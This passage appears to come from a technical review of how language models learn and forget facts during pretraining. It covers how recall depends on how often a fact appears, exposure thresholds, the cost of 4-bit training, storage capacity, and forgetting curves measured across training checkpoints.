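The weak early correlation more likely reflects the model's inability to answer many questions yet than the way the facts were counted. The counts cover the whole corpus, but by step 5,000 the model had processed only about 1% of the tokens it would process by step 400,000. If the text was well shuffled, counting only the processed text would reduce every fact's count by about the same factor, which would not weaken a correlation with the logarithm of the count.

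Liu and colleagues collected one answer per fact in each language, so the "probability of recall" in their correlation must be the share of correct answers among facts with similar counts. Their correlation of 0.93 is therefore not comparable with the 0.1 to 0.4 that Mallen and colleagues reported for single questions.

The correlation also pools all 12 languages. OLMo's training data is mostly English, so English facts tend to have higher counts and higher recall, while Arabic and Korean facts tend to be lower on both. These differences between languages could explain part of the pooled trend, but not all of it, since Liu and colleagues found that recall also rose with frequency within each language.

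### How much does a threshold add?

For English facts, the threshold rule was hardly better than always predicting recall. The rule can be checked the same way in the other languages, but where the model recalls few facts, as in Arabic, the baseline is always predicting no recall.

The table makes this comparison using Liu and colleagues' published counts of correct and incorrect forecasts. It excludes facts whose names are spelled the same in another of the 12 languages.

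| Language | Best threshold (documents) | Facts recalled | Accuracy of the same guess for every fact | Accuracy of the threshold rule | Extra facts forecast correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3,485 | 17.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 1 |
| Catalan | 2,506 | 40.4% | 59.6% | 60.4% | 8 |
| Chinese | 502 | 26.3% | 73.7% | 74.6% | 10 |
| English | 108 | 81.7% | 81.7% | 82.2% | 4 |
| French | 19 | 60.4% | 60.4% | 62.4% | 18 |
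| Greek | 483 | 16.6% | 83.4% | 83.5% | 2 |
| Japanese | 352 | 18.4% | 81.6% | 81.8% | 3 |
| Korean | 402 | 20.0% | 80.0% | 80.1% | 1 |
| Russian | 201 | 31.0% | 69.0% | 70.2% | 13 |
| Spanish | 5 | 53.3% | 53.3% | 58.5% | 49 |
| Turkish | 3,068 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 63.6% | 11 |
| Ukrainian | 219 | 22.3% | 77.7% | 77.8% | 1 |

Across all the languages, the threshold rule gets only 121 more forecasts right out of 12,906, an improvement of less than one percentage point. Only Spanish improves by more than about two points. The rule looks most accurate in the languages where the model recalls either very many facts or very few, because a constant guess works well there.

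The thresholds also do not show how many exposures a fact needs. In Arabic, only one fact is above the threshold of 3,485, so the rule predicts that the model will recall almost none of the facts. In English, only 18 facts are below the threshold of 108. Liu and colleagues repeatedly chose a new threshold using a random 90% of the facts, and the English threshold was usually between 1 and 146, with no change in accuracy.

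Frequency can still help predict whether the model will recall a single fact, but a yes-or-no forecast can hide this. If recall rises from 60% to 95% as facts become more common, the best yes-or-no forecast is "yes" every time, even though frequency clearly matters. In Russian, the model recalled 81% of the facts above the threshold and 30% of those below it. In French, the figures were 66% and 47%. A forecast that gave probabilities could use these differences to score better on a measure such as log loss.

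The model still recalled some facts below the threshold in languages other than English, and it had probably learned many of them from English text. For those facts, the count in the language of the question underestimates the relevant exposures.

### Facts gained and lost during training

A final checkpoint can't show whether a model once recalled facts that it later forgot. Gottesman and colleagues tested their 1-billion-parameter LMEnt model on PopQA every 20,000 steps. For each interval, they counted the chunks that contained both the subject and the answer. A fact counted as learned if the model got it wrong at the start of the interval and right at the end, and as forgotten if the reverse happened.

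Both learning and forgetting were more common among frequent facts. Across all intervals, the model forgot 5.2% of the facts with more than 1,000 co-occurrences and learned 8% of those with 1 to 10, so frequency alone did not determine which facts it learned or kept.

Frequent facts may account for more of the forgetting because the model could recall few rare facts to begin with, and it can forget only what it could recall. To compare how securely it held frequent and rare facts, one would have to divide the number forgotten in each group by the number it could recall at the start of the interval. Some losses may also be small changes in probability. If the correct answer is only slightly more probable than a wrong one, a slight shift in the weights is enough to reverse their order.

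The model learned the largest share of facts in the last interval, even though the learning rate was lowest then. The timing also varied by relation, as the model learned most about countries between steps 80,000 and 100,000 but most about religions between steps 60,000 and 80,000.

Gottesman and colleagues also checked whether the text named the subject and answer explicitly or used expressions like "he" and "the team". Among facts with more than 1,000 co-occurrences, those the model answered correctly had a higher proportion of explicit mentions. Facts with the same count can differ in how clearly the text states them. The rarest facts showed no such difference because all their mentions were explicit.

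### The same text, different architectures

The frequency effect appears in more than one kind of model. Christoph and colleagues trained eight models, with 172 to 432 million parameters, on the same Wikipedia text. Four were GPT-2 and Llama models, which are transformers, the design behind most large language models. The other four were xLSTM and Mamba2 models, which update a running summary of the text as they process it.

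All eight models recalled between 26% and 33% of the facts that appeared in fewer than 1,024 sentences, and between 79% and 89% of the more common ones. On the rarer facts, Llama came first and Mamba2 second at both sizes, and larger models beat smaller ones of the same type. On the common facts, the four transformers scored 83–89% and the other four models 79–82%, with no consistent advantage for the larger models. But only about 3% of the test facts were this common, so the differences between models on these facts are less certain.

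The models also chose their answers from a list, which makes lucky guesses more likely than in free generation. This matters most for rare facts, which the models recall less often.

Christoph and colleagues then tracked recall during training, counting only the sentences the model had seen by each checkpoint. For the larger Mamba2 model, accuracy among facts with a given low count settled fairly early. One would expect this if recall depends mainly on the number of exposures so far and much less on how far training has progressed.

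### Is the curve logistic, or is there a threshold?

Christoph and colleagues summarized their results with a formula for the probability of recalling a fact that appears in x sentences:

P = 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)ᵅ

The exponent α, which measures how quickly a model learns from additional exposures, ranged from 0.084 for the smaller GPT-2 model to 0.120 for the larger Llama model. For that Llama model, the formula gives the following probabilities.

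| Sentences containing the fact | Predicted recall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 1 | 19% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 71% |

The 12% recall at zero matching sentences can come from lucky guesses, related facts, or exposures that the sentence search missed. The formula also underestimates recall of frequent facts. The larger Llama model recalled 85% of the facts with at least 1,024 sentences, but the formula predicts 85% only at about 2.5 million. Most facts in the test are rare, so they probably influenced the fit most.

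A logistic curve, the S-shape of the ACT-R recall equation, may do better here. A curve through the formula's values for 1 and 10 sentences gives 71% for 1,000 sentences and 84% for 10,000. This is only a rough check because it uses fitted values, not the underlying data.

The curve is much shallower than typical ACT-R settings would produce, whatever its exact shape. BLOOM's accuracy rose from 25% to 55% as the number of documents increased a thousandfold, so each doubling multiplied the odds of a correct answer by only about 1.14. Smith and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to their reference scores, and each doubling of the published work on a topic multiplied the odds by about 1.15, if their quality score is read as a probability. With the ACT-R noise parameter s at 0.4, each doubling would multiply the odds by 5.7, and s would have to be about 5 to match BLOOM.

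Recall of each fact improves faster with exposure than this curve shows, because errors in the counts flatten the curve. If every count were three times too high, the curve would only shift sideways. But if some counts are nearly right and others are far too high, facts with very different true exposures end up in the same group, which makes the rise in recall look more gradual.

Differences between facts have the same effect. Suppose that each fact has its own sharp threshold, below which the model never recalls it and above which it always does. The share of facts recalled after n exposures is then the share whose threshold is n or lower. If the logarithms of the thresholds follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with center μ and width σ, that share is

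1 / (1 + exp(−(ln n − μ)/σ))

ACT-R predicts this same curve for exposures spread evenly over training, with σ in place of the noise parameter s, so both explanations fit an average over many facts equally well. Under the threshold explanation, BLOOM's results would mean that about a quarter of the facts need at most 10 documents to be recalled and nearly half need more than 10,000.

In Smith and colleagues' theory, a model recalls a concept when the strength of its trace exceeds the interference from everything else the model has stored. Each concept has a sharp cutoff, but the proportion of concepts above their cutoffs changes smoothly. Smith and colleagues say that their data are consistent with a logistic curve but do not rule out other curves.

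The correlation of 0.93 is also not decisive, because it measures how well a straight line fits the probability of recall, while ACT-R predicts a straight line for the log-odds. The two are almost the same when the probability is between about 20% and 80%, but they differ more at the extremes, where there is less data. At the low end, Kandpal and colleagues and *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), which repeats their kind of count for newer models, both drop facts with a count of zero because entity linking may have missed the relevant text.

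The data make it very unlikely that all facts need the same number of exposures. If they did, accuracy would jump at that number, and only enormous errors in the counts could spread that jump over a thousandfold range. The forgetting that Gottesman and colleagues observed is also evidence against any fixed threshold on total exposures, even one that differs from fact to fact. The total never falls, so a model that had passed the threshold for a fact should keep recalling it.

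## How many exposures does a fact need, and what changes the number?

In the experiment that comes closest to answering this directly, small models trained on web text needed about 10 to 100 exposures to learn a fact. In some other experiments, fewer than 16 exposures were usually enough, while in others 3,000 had almost no effect. The number depends on the model's size, the rest of its training data, the stage of training and the numerical precision of the computation.

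The number of exposures a fact needs also depends on what counts as learning. Christoph and colleagues note that learning a fact may not be a yes-or-no event, so the number needed is the one that gives a chosen probability of recall, such as 50%.

### A curve with known exposure counts

In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained a model with 42.5 million parameters from scratch on a billion tokens of educational web pages mixed with short biographies of 20,000 invented people. The biographies made up 7.2% of the tokens. Each person had six attributes, such as a birth city and an employer. Lu and Zhang divided the people evenly into nine groups. People in the first group appeared once in the training text, people in the second group twice, and so on, doubling up to 256 times. Each appearance was a biography with its sentences in random order.

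Lu and Zhang's model rarely learned facts that it had seen eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures. If the rise spans that whole range, each doubling of exposures multiplies the odds of recall by about 2.3, compared with only 1.14 for BLOOM's trivia answers. If miscounting and differences between facts flatten the curves from natural data, we would expect Lu and Zhang's curve to be steeper, because their facts all have the same form and their counts are exact. Their test was fairly easy, though, because each question repeated a sentence pattern from training and only the first token of the answer had to be right.

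Models of the same design needed far fewer exposures when they were trained only on biographies. They picked the correct value from an attribute's possible values for 83% of the facts that appeared 4 to 16 times in training.

### Why 4-bit training needs more exposures

Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Developers commonly use 16 bits for each number. Newer chips can work with 4 bits, which takes less computing power but is less precise. Lu and Zhang trained the same models with a 16-bit format and with a simulation of NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, and compared the two recall curves.

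Lu and Zhang express the difference between the 16-bit and 4-bit models as an exposure multiplier. If the 16-bit model reaches 50% recall at 30 exposures and the 4-bit model reaches it at 45, the multiplier at that level is 1.5. They average the logarithm of this ratio over recall levels from 20% to 80%. The multiplier was 1.52 in web text and 1.32 when the models trained only on biographies. In web text it was nearly the same at 30%, 50% and 70% recall, so 4-bit training seems to reduce the effect of every exposure by about a third. In the logistic recall equation, this reduction has the same effect as a higher threshold τ.

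Developers could easily miss this, because they usually judge training by the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. The loss rose by only 2% in web text and 0.5% with biographies alone. In the web experiment, the test text contained none of the biographies. In the biography test, half of the fact-stating tokens came from people who appeared 256 times, whom both models knew. The loss on fact-stating tokens rose by 0.32 when Lu and Zhang weighted every fact equally, but by only 0.04 when they weighted facts by frequency.

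The model needs the extra exposures partly because rounding adds noise to the gradient, which is used to calculate how each weight should change. Adam, a widely used training method, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's usual size. Noise inflates that estimate, so every update gets smaller. The updates also contain some of the noise, so less of each one comes from the fact in the text.

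To separate the two effects, Lu and Zhang added artificial noise to 16-bit training, at twice the strength of the 4-bit errors. At first they let the noise affect only the size estimate. This acted like a lower learning rate, and the harm faded as training went on. The noise in the steps caused about two thirds of the total harm, and its effect did not fade. Raising the learning rate to make up for the smaller steps did not help. Real 4-bit training also makes systematic errors, which this experiment leaves out, so the proportions may differ there.

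Part of the multiplier comes from testing the 4-bit model with 4-bit arithmetic. Testing it with 16-bit arithmetic lowered the multiplier to 1.30 in web text and 1.26 with biographies alone. Comparing the models at equal loss instead of after equal amounts of text gave a multiplier of about 1.2. None of the models had more than 100 million parameters, and nobody knows whether the multiplier is the same for models a thousand times larger.

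### The plateau before a model learns any facts

Exposures early in training may do very little to help a model recall a fact. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on invented biographies and tracked its predictions throughout. The model quickly learned which universities, cities and dates were common. Its predictions then stopped improving for a while, when they were no better than predictions made without any information about the individual. It began to learn which attributes belonged to each person only after this plateau.

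The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people in the data. Everyone appeared equally often, so doubling the number of people halved how often each one appeared. The plateau therefore ended after roughly the same number of exposures per person, however many people there were.

Zucchet and colleagues trace the delay to attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. To learn where someone was born, the model has to link the city to the name. At first, when predicting the city, it attends mostly to other words, so learning from its errors hardly changes how it processes the name. During the plateau it gradually attends more to the name.

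They tested this explanation by training new models with attention patterns taken from another model at different points in its training. Patterns from very early in training made the new models learn more slowly than untrained patterns did. After that, later patterns made them learn faster, and models given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau.

The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others. Seeing some people often apparently helps the model build attention patterns that work for everyone. The plateau was shortest when a person's frequency was inversely proportional to their rank raised to a power between 0.6 and 0.8, so that the tenth most common person appeared about a fifth as often as the most common one. When frequencies were more unequal than this, the plateau grew again, probably because the model overfitted to a few people.

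The number of exposures a rare fact needs therefore depends partly on how often other facts of the same kind appeared in training. Zucchet and colleagues also conclude that the final model does not retain data from before the plateau ended. Two facts with 50 exposures each could have very different chances of recall if half of one fact's exposures came during the plateau. The researchers suspect that similar plateaus occur in training on natural text, but their experiments used only biographies.

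### How much a model can hold

A model could also fail to learn a fact because it has no storage capacity left. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, so choosing among 200 equally likely birth cities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. The attributes of each invented person in their data total 47.6 bits. They trained models with up to half a billion parameters on the attributes of as many as 20 million of these people, then calculated from the accuracy of each model's predictions how many bits it must have stored.

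The models stored at most about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and at most about 1 bit after 100. At those limits, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the attributes of about 4.2 million people after 1,000 exposures to each, or 2.1 million after 100, ignoring the few extra bits for names.

These limits apply to models with more to learn than they can store. When the facts needed no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of them in 1,000 exposures. Storing two bits per parameter instead of one took ten times as many exposures.

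A lack of storage capacity alone does not explain why large models miss rare facts. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. BLOOM has 25 times as many parameters, yet it got three quarters of the trivia questions wrong when its training data contained only about ten matching documents.

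The other text in the training data seems to matter more. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on seven tokens of junk for every token of useful text. After 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. The loss shrank to a factor of 3 after 300 exposures, 1.5 after 600 and 1.3 after 1,000. Putting a special token in front of all the useful text reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one. The web address at the top of a Wikipedia article might have the same effect, because the model can learn that text from that source is worth storing.

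Lowering a model's precision after training has a different effect from the 4-bit training above. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded a finished model's weights to 8 bits, it lost almost nothing. When they rounded the weights to 4 bits, it kept only about 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. Compressing a model to 4 bits after training can therefore make it lose facts it learned from many exposures.

### A threshold that depends on the rest of the text

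The most extreme case of competition with other text comes from *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models with 70 million parameters on a mixture of web pages and biographies of 320,000 invented people, and varied the share of biographies. Most of the models trained on 32 billion tokens. The exposure counts in the table are estimates based on the paper's figure of about 100 exposures at a 10% share.

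| Share of biographies | Exposures per person | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 200 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 250 | 0.8% |
| 30% | 300 | 7.3% |
| 35% | 350 | 27.5% |
| 40% | 400 | 40.4% |
| 45% | 450 | 58.1% |
| 20%, with 16 times as much text | 3,000 | near 0% |

Learning depended on how often a person came up relative to everything else in the training data, and training for longer did not make up for a low rate. The other rows of the table suggest that a fact needs about 300 exposures, but the model in the last row had ten times as many and still learned almost nothing. Each person appeared about 6 times per billion tokens in its training data, while accuracy in the shorter runs rose sharply at about 9 times per billion.

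Gu, Lyu and colleagues explain this as a knapsack problem. A model with limited capacity minimizes its overall loss by using each bit where it most improves predictions. A bit used to store a fact helps only when that fact comes up, so its value is proportional to the fact's frequency. A bit used on general web text helps a small model a lot, but it helps a large model less because the large model has already learned the most useful patterns. If storing a fact would lower the loss less than using the same bits on web text, the model reaches a lower loss by not storing the fact at all.

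This gives a prediction about model size. Suppose the loss on web text falls with capacity M as a constant plus A × M⁻ᵃ. The value of one more bit is then A × a × M⁻⁽ᵃ⁺¹⁾, and a fact is worth storing only if its frequency is above a threshold proportional to

1 / Mᵃ⁺¹

Gu, Lyu and colleagues estimated a at 0.283 from the loss on web text, so the threshold frequency should be inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.283. To test this, they trained models of several sizes on facts about 10,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others, and measured the frequency below which accuracy dropped under 80%. The measured exponent was 1.152, which means that a model ten times larger can learn facts that appear about one-fourteenth as often.

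Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the popularity needed for 60% accuracy on PopQA questions, measured by Wikipedia page views, generally fell as a power of model size. The rate differed between families.

The theory also predicts that a model may learn more facts if it is trained on fewer. Dropping some people while keeping the total share of biographies the same makes each remaining person appear more often, which can lift them above the threshold. In a test with a 410-million-parameter model and 1.28 million people, accuracy was near zero with the full set. It rose to 37% with a random half of the people and 40% with 56% of them, but fell back to near zero with 62.5%.

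These results agree quite well with Lu and Zhang's when exposures are expressed as a rate, although the raw counts appear to conflict. Lu and Zhang's model learned from 10 to 100 exposures in web text, but it was trained on only a billion tokens. Its facts therefore came up 10 to 100 times per billion tokens, at or above the rate at which the 70-million-parameter model began to learn. The comparison is rough because the models and data also differed in other ways.

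The junk experiment is harder to reconcile, because more exposures at the same ratio largely repaired the damage there. The knapsack theory could explain this if the junk contained little worth learning, whereas web text continually supplies material that is a better use of a small model's capacity.

The theory describes the best possible use of a fixed capacity, and real training only approximates this. Gu, Lyu and colleagues also expect changes to be less abrupt in natural text, where facts differ in difficulty and may have different thresholds. The forgetting that Gottesman and colleagues observed is compatible with a threshold on the rate of exposures, but not with one on the total number.

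### An equation for model size and topic frequency

The controlled experiments use tiny models and invented people. Smith and colleagues, by contrast, tested existing models, some with hundreds of billions of parameters, on scholarly references. They asked each model for ten references per topic and got about 8,900 in all. A checking service, SourceVerify, looked up every reference and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the records it found. It scored references higher for matching details and lower for contradictions. A language model then scored each reference's relevance to the topic, and multiplying the two scores gave the reference's quality, from 0 to 1.

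For 16 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, Smith and colleagues fitted the equation

quality = logistic(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in the OpenAlex database, and logistic(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the same curve as in the ACT-R recall equation. All 16 models are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. The paper does not give the unit of P, but it must be billions. If P were the plain number of parameters, the equation would predict a near-perfect score on every topic even for a model with a billion parameters, but the smallest Llama scored 0.08.

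Quality is one half when the expression in parentheses is zero. For a model with 70 billion parameters, log₁₀ P is 1.845, so S must be about 220,000, a little less than the number of works on environmental science. A model with 405 billion parameters needs only about 800 works, close to the number for mini-grid electrification. A model with 8 billion needs about 240 million, far more than any topic in the study has.

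Model size thus has much more effect than topic frequency. A tenfold increase in P adds 1.48 inside the parentheses and a tenfold increase in S adds 0.46, so S would have to grow about 1,650-fold to match a tenfold larger model. Gu, Lyu and colleagues found that a tenfold larger model lowers the required frequency only about 14-fold. The two figures would agree if a typical fact's exposures grew as about the 0.36 power of the number of works on its topic. Such slow growth is plausible because new papers add new facts as well as repeating old ones, but nobody has measured it.

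### The signal-to-noise argument

Smith and colleagues motivate the equation with a theory in which a model represents each concept as a direction in a space with N dimensions. When there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions have to overlap, which is called superposition. Two random directions overlap by about 1/√N, so retrieving one concept also retrieves a little of many others, and this interference acts as noise.

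The theory assumes that a concept's signal is its training frequency f raised to some power b, and that the model recalls the concept if

fᵇ > 1/√N

Word and topic frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common item has a frequency proportional to k⁻ᶻ. Smith and colleagues estimate z at 1.23 from OpenAlex. Putting this into the inequality shows that the model recalls the most common concepts up to a cutoff rank, which grows as

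N^(1/(2zb))

If b is 1, quadrupling N halves the noise and lets the model recall about 1.76 times as many concepts.

Two more assumptions connect this to quantities researchers can look up. The number of usable dimensions N grows as a power of P, and the frequency of each concept within a topic grows as a power of S. The logarithm of the share of concepts recalled is then a weighted sum of log P and log S plus a constant, as in the fitted equation.

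Smith and colleagues chose the logistic curve as a convenient way to keep the score between 0 and 1; they did not derive it from the theory, which can give a share above 1. They cannot check the three power laws separately because they can measure only the combined effect. The noise term does not account for the number or strength of active competing concepts. A model that can list any ten references will probably list those it recalls best, so its score does not fairly represent its recall across the topic.

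Another result does fit the theory. If larger models have less noise, the extra references they recall should be less cited. Among correctly recalled papers, the median citation count was 2,419 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter model.

### How far to trust the equation

Model size accounts for 42% of the variation in quality across models and topics, and topic frequency for another 18%. Much of the remaining 40% comes from differences between models of the same size. For example, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 scored 0.32 and 0.05.

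DeepSeek V4 Pro was not used to fit the equation, so it provides a rough check. It has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only some of them for each token. The equation predicts a quality of 0.91 on climate change, and the model scored 0.90. On the rarest topic, the model scored 0.43, below the predicted 0.56.

Smith and colleagues estimate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rarest topic, but their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Rounding does not explain the difference, because coefficients that round to the published values give at most about 35 trillion. Both estimates extrapolate to a model at least 80 times larger than any in the fit.

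The design is also observational. Nobody varied a topic's frequency while keeping the model the same, and larger models often have better training data. Matthew Smith, the first author, co-founded SourceVerify. The other four authors ran the human check of its results. Its ratings matched the human ratings 94% of the time, and it never accepted a reference that people considered fake. The team has released the scored references for most models.

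The main difficulty in predicting recall from exposure history is that S counts works on a topic, not exposures to a fact. The training data may contain a famous paper on a small topic thousands of times and an ignored paper on a huge topic only once.

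## How does a fact fade after its last exposure?

Language models forget some of the facts they learn, as Gottesman and colleagues saw in successive checkpoints of LMEnt. Researchers measure how fast a memory fades by adding new text at a known training step and testing the model repeatedly as it trains on other text. In these experiments, much of the new text's effect disappears quickly, and the rest fades more and more slowly. The speed of forgetting depends strongly on the learning rate, which usually falls during training.

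One experiment tracks the probability a model assigns to invented facts. Others track the wording of sentences, the likelihood of whole documents, or links between search queries and web pages. None directly measures how the chance of recalling a fact declines with the time since its last exposure, so forecasting recall requires combining evidence from all of them.

### The first forgetting curves

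In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained a model once on held-out text and then continued with its normal training data, the 103 million tokens of WikiText-103. They measured the share of positions in the held-out text where the model ranked the correct next token first. This share fell quickly and then leveled off at what they call the forgetting baseline. The baseline was higher for larger models, so they concluded that larger models forget less.

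The score covers every word in the text, including words that a model could predict without having seen the text. Larger models predict unseen text better, so part of their higher baseline may not come from memory. The baseline is also less stable than it looks, because in many of the experiments the model's loss on the held-out text kept getting worse after the share had leveled off. The model was still assigning lower and lower probabilities to words that it ranked first.

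In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, Orhan (2023) trained GPT-J on 600 sentences from recent blog posts, showing it each one three times, and then on news sentences for up to 100,000 steps. To test recall, Orhan gave the model the first half of a blog sentence to complete. Its score dropped steeply over roughly the first ten steps of news training and then declined slowly. After 100,000 steps, the model could still complete some of the blog sentences almost perfectly.

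Recognition lasted longer than recall. In the recognition test, the model only had to give a studied sentence a higher probability than a new one. After about ten steps, the model could no longer complete the sequences of random words it had studied, but it still gave them a higher probability than new sequences. Training can therefore leave a trace that is too weak for the model to produce the answer.

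Orhan points out that studies of human long-term memory often find the same fast drop and then slow decline, but did not fit an equation to the model's curve. The timing of the forgetting may differ in ordinary training, because Orhan searched for the learning rates and batch sizes that gave the best memory scores.

### Invented facts in OLMo's training data

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured how facts fade after a model last sees them. They took OLMo checkpoints from after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens of training, and resumed training on OLMo's own corpus with 120 invented passages added. One describes a government of Mars that opens embassies on two of Jupiter's moons. The model saw 40 of the passages once, 40 as ten identical copies, and 40 in ten different wordings, with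 100 steps between exposures. It then trained for another 1,500 steps without them.

At each step, Chang and colleagues measured the log-probability of the last phrase in each test sentence. Some test sentences came word for word from a passage, some reworded one of its sentences, and some combined information from several.

The log-probability jumped after each exposure and then fell until the next one. The jump took several steps to peak because the training method carries part of each update into the following ones. The first exposure had the largest effect, and later ones added roughly the same amount each. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model, but later checkpoints of the same model gained no more than earlier ones.

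To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues define retainability, R, as the share of the peak gain that is left t steps after the peak that follows the last exposure:

R(t) = (log-probability at t − log-probability before the first exposure) / (peak log-probability − log-probability before the first exposure)

Suppose an answer has a log-probability of −6 before the model is trained on the passage, −5 at the peak, and −5.65 some time later. The peak gain is 1 and the remaining gain is 0.35, so R is 0.35.

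Identical copies raised the log-probability more than varied wordings did, even on the reworded test sentences. But the gain from identical copies faded faster, and by the end of the experiment the two gains were about equal. Chang and colleagues suggest that this faster fading is one reason removing duplicates from training data improves models. The difference in fading was small, though, and for the reworded sentences it had disappeared at the latest checkpoint.

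### What kind of power law is it?

When Chang and colleagues plotted average retainability against the logarithm of elapsed steps, the points fell close to a straight line:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a × log(t₂/t₁)

The decay constant, a, ranged from 0.14 to 0.26 for the 7-billion-parameter model, depending on the checkpoint, the type of test sentence, and whether the copies were identical. The line explained more than 80% of the variation for copied and reworded sentences, and more than 65% for sentences that combined information.

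The paper does not give the base of the logarithm, but its other numbers show that it is 10. It reports the point at which each line would reach zero as the log of a number of tokens, usually about 11. In base 10 that is 100 billion tokens, or about 24,000 steps. With natural logarithms it would be only 60,000 tokens, a seventieth of a single batch. The slopes must use base 10 too, because with natural logarithms a decay constant of 0.25 would erase the whole gain by about step 55, yet some of it remained more than 1,000 steps after the last exposure.

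With a decay constant of 0.25, each tenfold increase in elapsed time removes a quarter of the peak gain, and each doubling removes about 7.5% of it. Dividing these constants by 2.3 makes them comparable with those in equations that use natural logarithms, and gives a range of 0.06 to 0.11.

Each doubling of the time since the last exposure removes the same amount of the retained gain, so the line eventually crosses zero. Chang and colleagues describe this as a power law, but under a power law each doubling would remove the same percentage of the remaining gain.

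The probability of the answer does follow a power law, at least until the line reaches zero, because a straight-line fall in a logarithm is a power function of the quantity itself. If the peak gain is G in natural logarithms, the probability is proportional to

t^(−aG/2.3)

With a = 0.25 and G = 1, the exponent is about −0.11, so each doubling of elapsed time lowers the probability of the answer by about 7%.

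ACT-R predicts the same shape for a fact whose exposures all happened at about the same time, because the log-odds of recall then fall linearly with the logarithm of elapsed time, and log-odds and log-probability are almost the same for small probabilities. But the slope in ACT-R is d/s, which corresponds to aG/2.3, so the decay constant a is not an estimate of the human decay parameter d.

### The longest interval between exposures

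If the gain from an exposure disappears completely after some interval, the gains from exposures spaced further apart than that will never accumulate. Chang and colleagues call this interval the learnability threshold and suggest that it explains why models fail to learn long-tail facts no matter how long they train.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the lines reach zero between 72 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens after the peak. If a fact faded to zero after 100 billion tokens, it would need about 20 evenly spaced exposures to last through OLMo's training run of roughly two trillion tokens. Gu, Lyu and colleagues similarly found that small models learn a fact only if it comes up often enough relative to other text.

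These intervals are long extrapolations. Chang and colleagues observed the model for only about six billion tokens after the last exposure, and even the shortest interval is more than ten times as long. If the curve flattens before it reaches zero, as Orhan's recall curve for sentences seems to, widely separated exposures could still add up. Chang and colleagues expect the true threshold to differ from these estimates and to vary between kinds of facts, for example with the number of related facts in the data.

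They also did not test whether the model could state the answer. An exposure that raises the answer's probability from one in a million to two in a million counts as a gain of 0.69, but the model would still almost never recall the fact.

### A coin flip for each document

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) studied forgetting in a complete stage of a real training run. It measured the likelihood of documents, defined as the average log-probability the model gives each token. A document can become more likely because the model has picked up its phrasing or formatting, so this does not measure whether the model can recall the facts in it.

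Ai2 trained OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on four trillion tokens and then put it through a mid-training stage of 50 billion tokens and 23,852 updates. The learning rate fell linearly to zero during this stage. Banaei and colleagues reran the stage from the same checkpoint, with the same data in the same order, but replaced about 0.2% of the text with their own documents. They used Ai2's official run as the comparison.

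The researchers matched 7,814 pairs of documents on source, length and how predictable the text already was to the model, then flipped a coin to decide which document of each pair to insert. The main results come from 4,832 of these pairs, in which the model saw the inserted document once. These documents were scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer sites of StackExchange. The researchers had searched the earlier training data and excluded any document that shared a passage of at least 40 words with it.

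To measure the effect of an exposure, Banaei and colleagues took the change in each document's log-likelihood from the official run to their own, and subtracted the change for its partner, which they had left out. This corrects for the way training on some arXiv papers makes others more likely. Papers that the model had never seen gained 0.042 per token, while the effect of seeing a particular paper was only 0.023.

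On average, one exposure raised the log-likelihood by 0.022 per token at the end of the stage, making each token about 2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. The effect varied so much between documents that it rarely showed whether the model had seen a particular one. With a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the basic test correctly flagged only 3.8% of seen ones.

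### How the learning rate hides forgetting

In the final model, it hardly mattered when a document had appeared. The trend over the first 90% of the stage even rose slightly, by about 0.007 per token over 20,000 updates. Someone with only the final checkpoint could easily conclude that the model forgets nothing.

Intermediate checkpoints show that the model forgets a great deal. Banaei and colleagues scored each document every 1,000 updates. The effect was practically zero until the model trained on the document, then rose sharply, and then declined.

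| When the model saw the document | Effect at the first checkpoint afterward | Share left at the end | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.084 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.022 | 82% | 0.018 |

Early documents made a much larger impression because the learning rate was high, but the long training that followed eroded most of it. Late documents made a small impression that had little time to fade. The differences in initial impression and fading almost cancel out, so documents have nearly the same influence on the final model regardless of when they appeared in training. With a different learning-rate schedule, these differences would generally not cancel.

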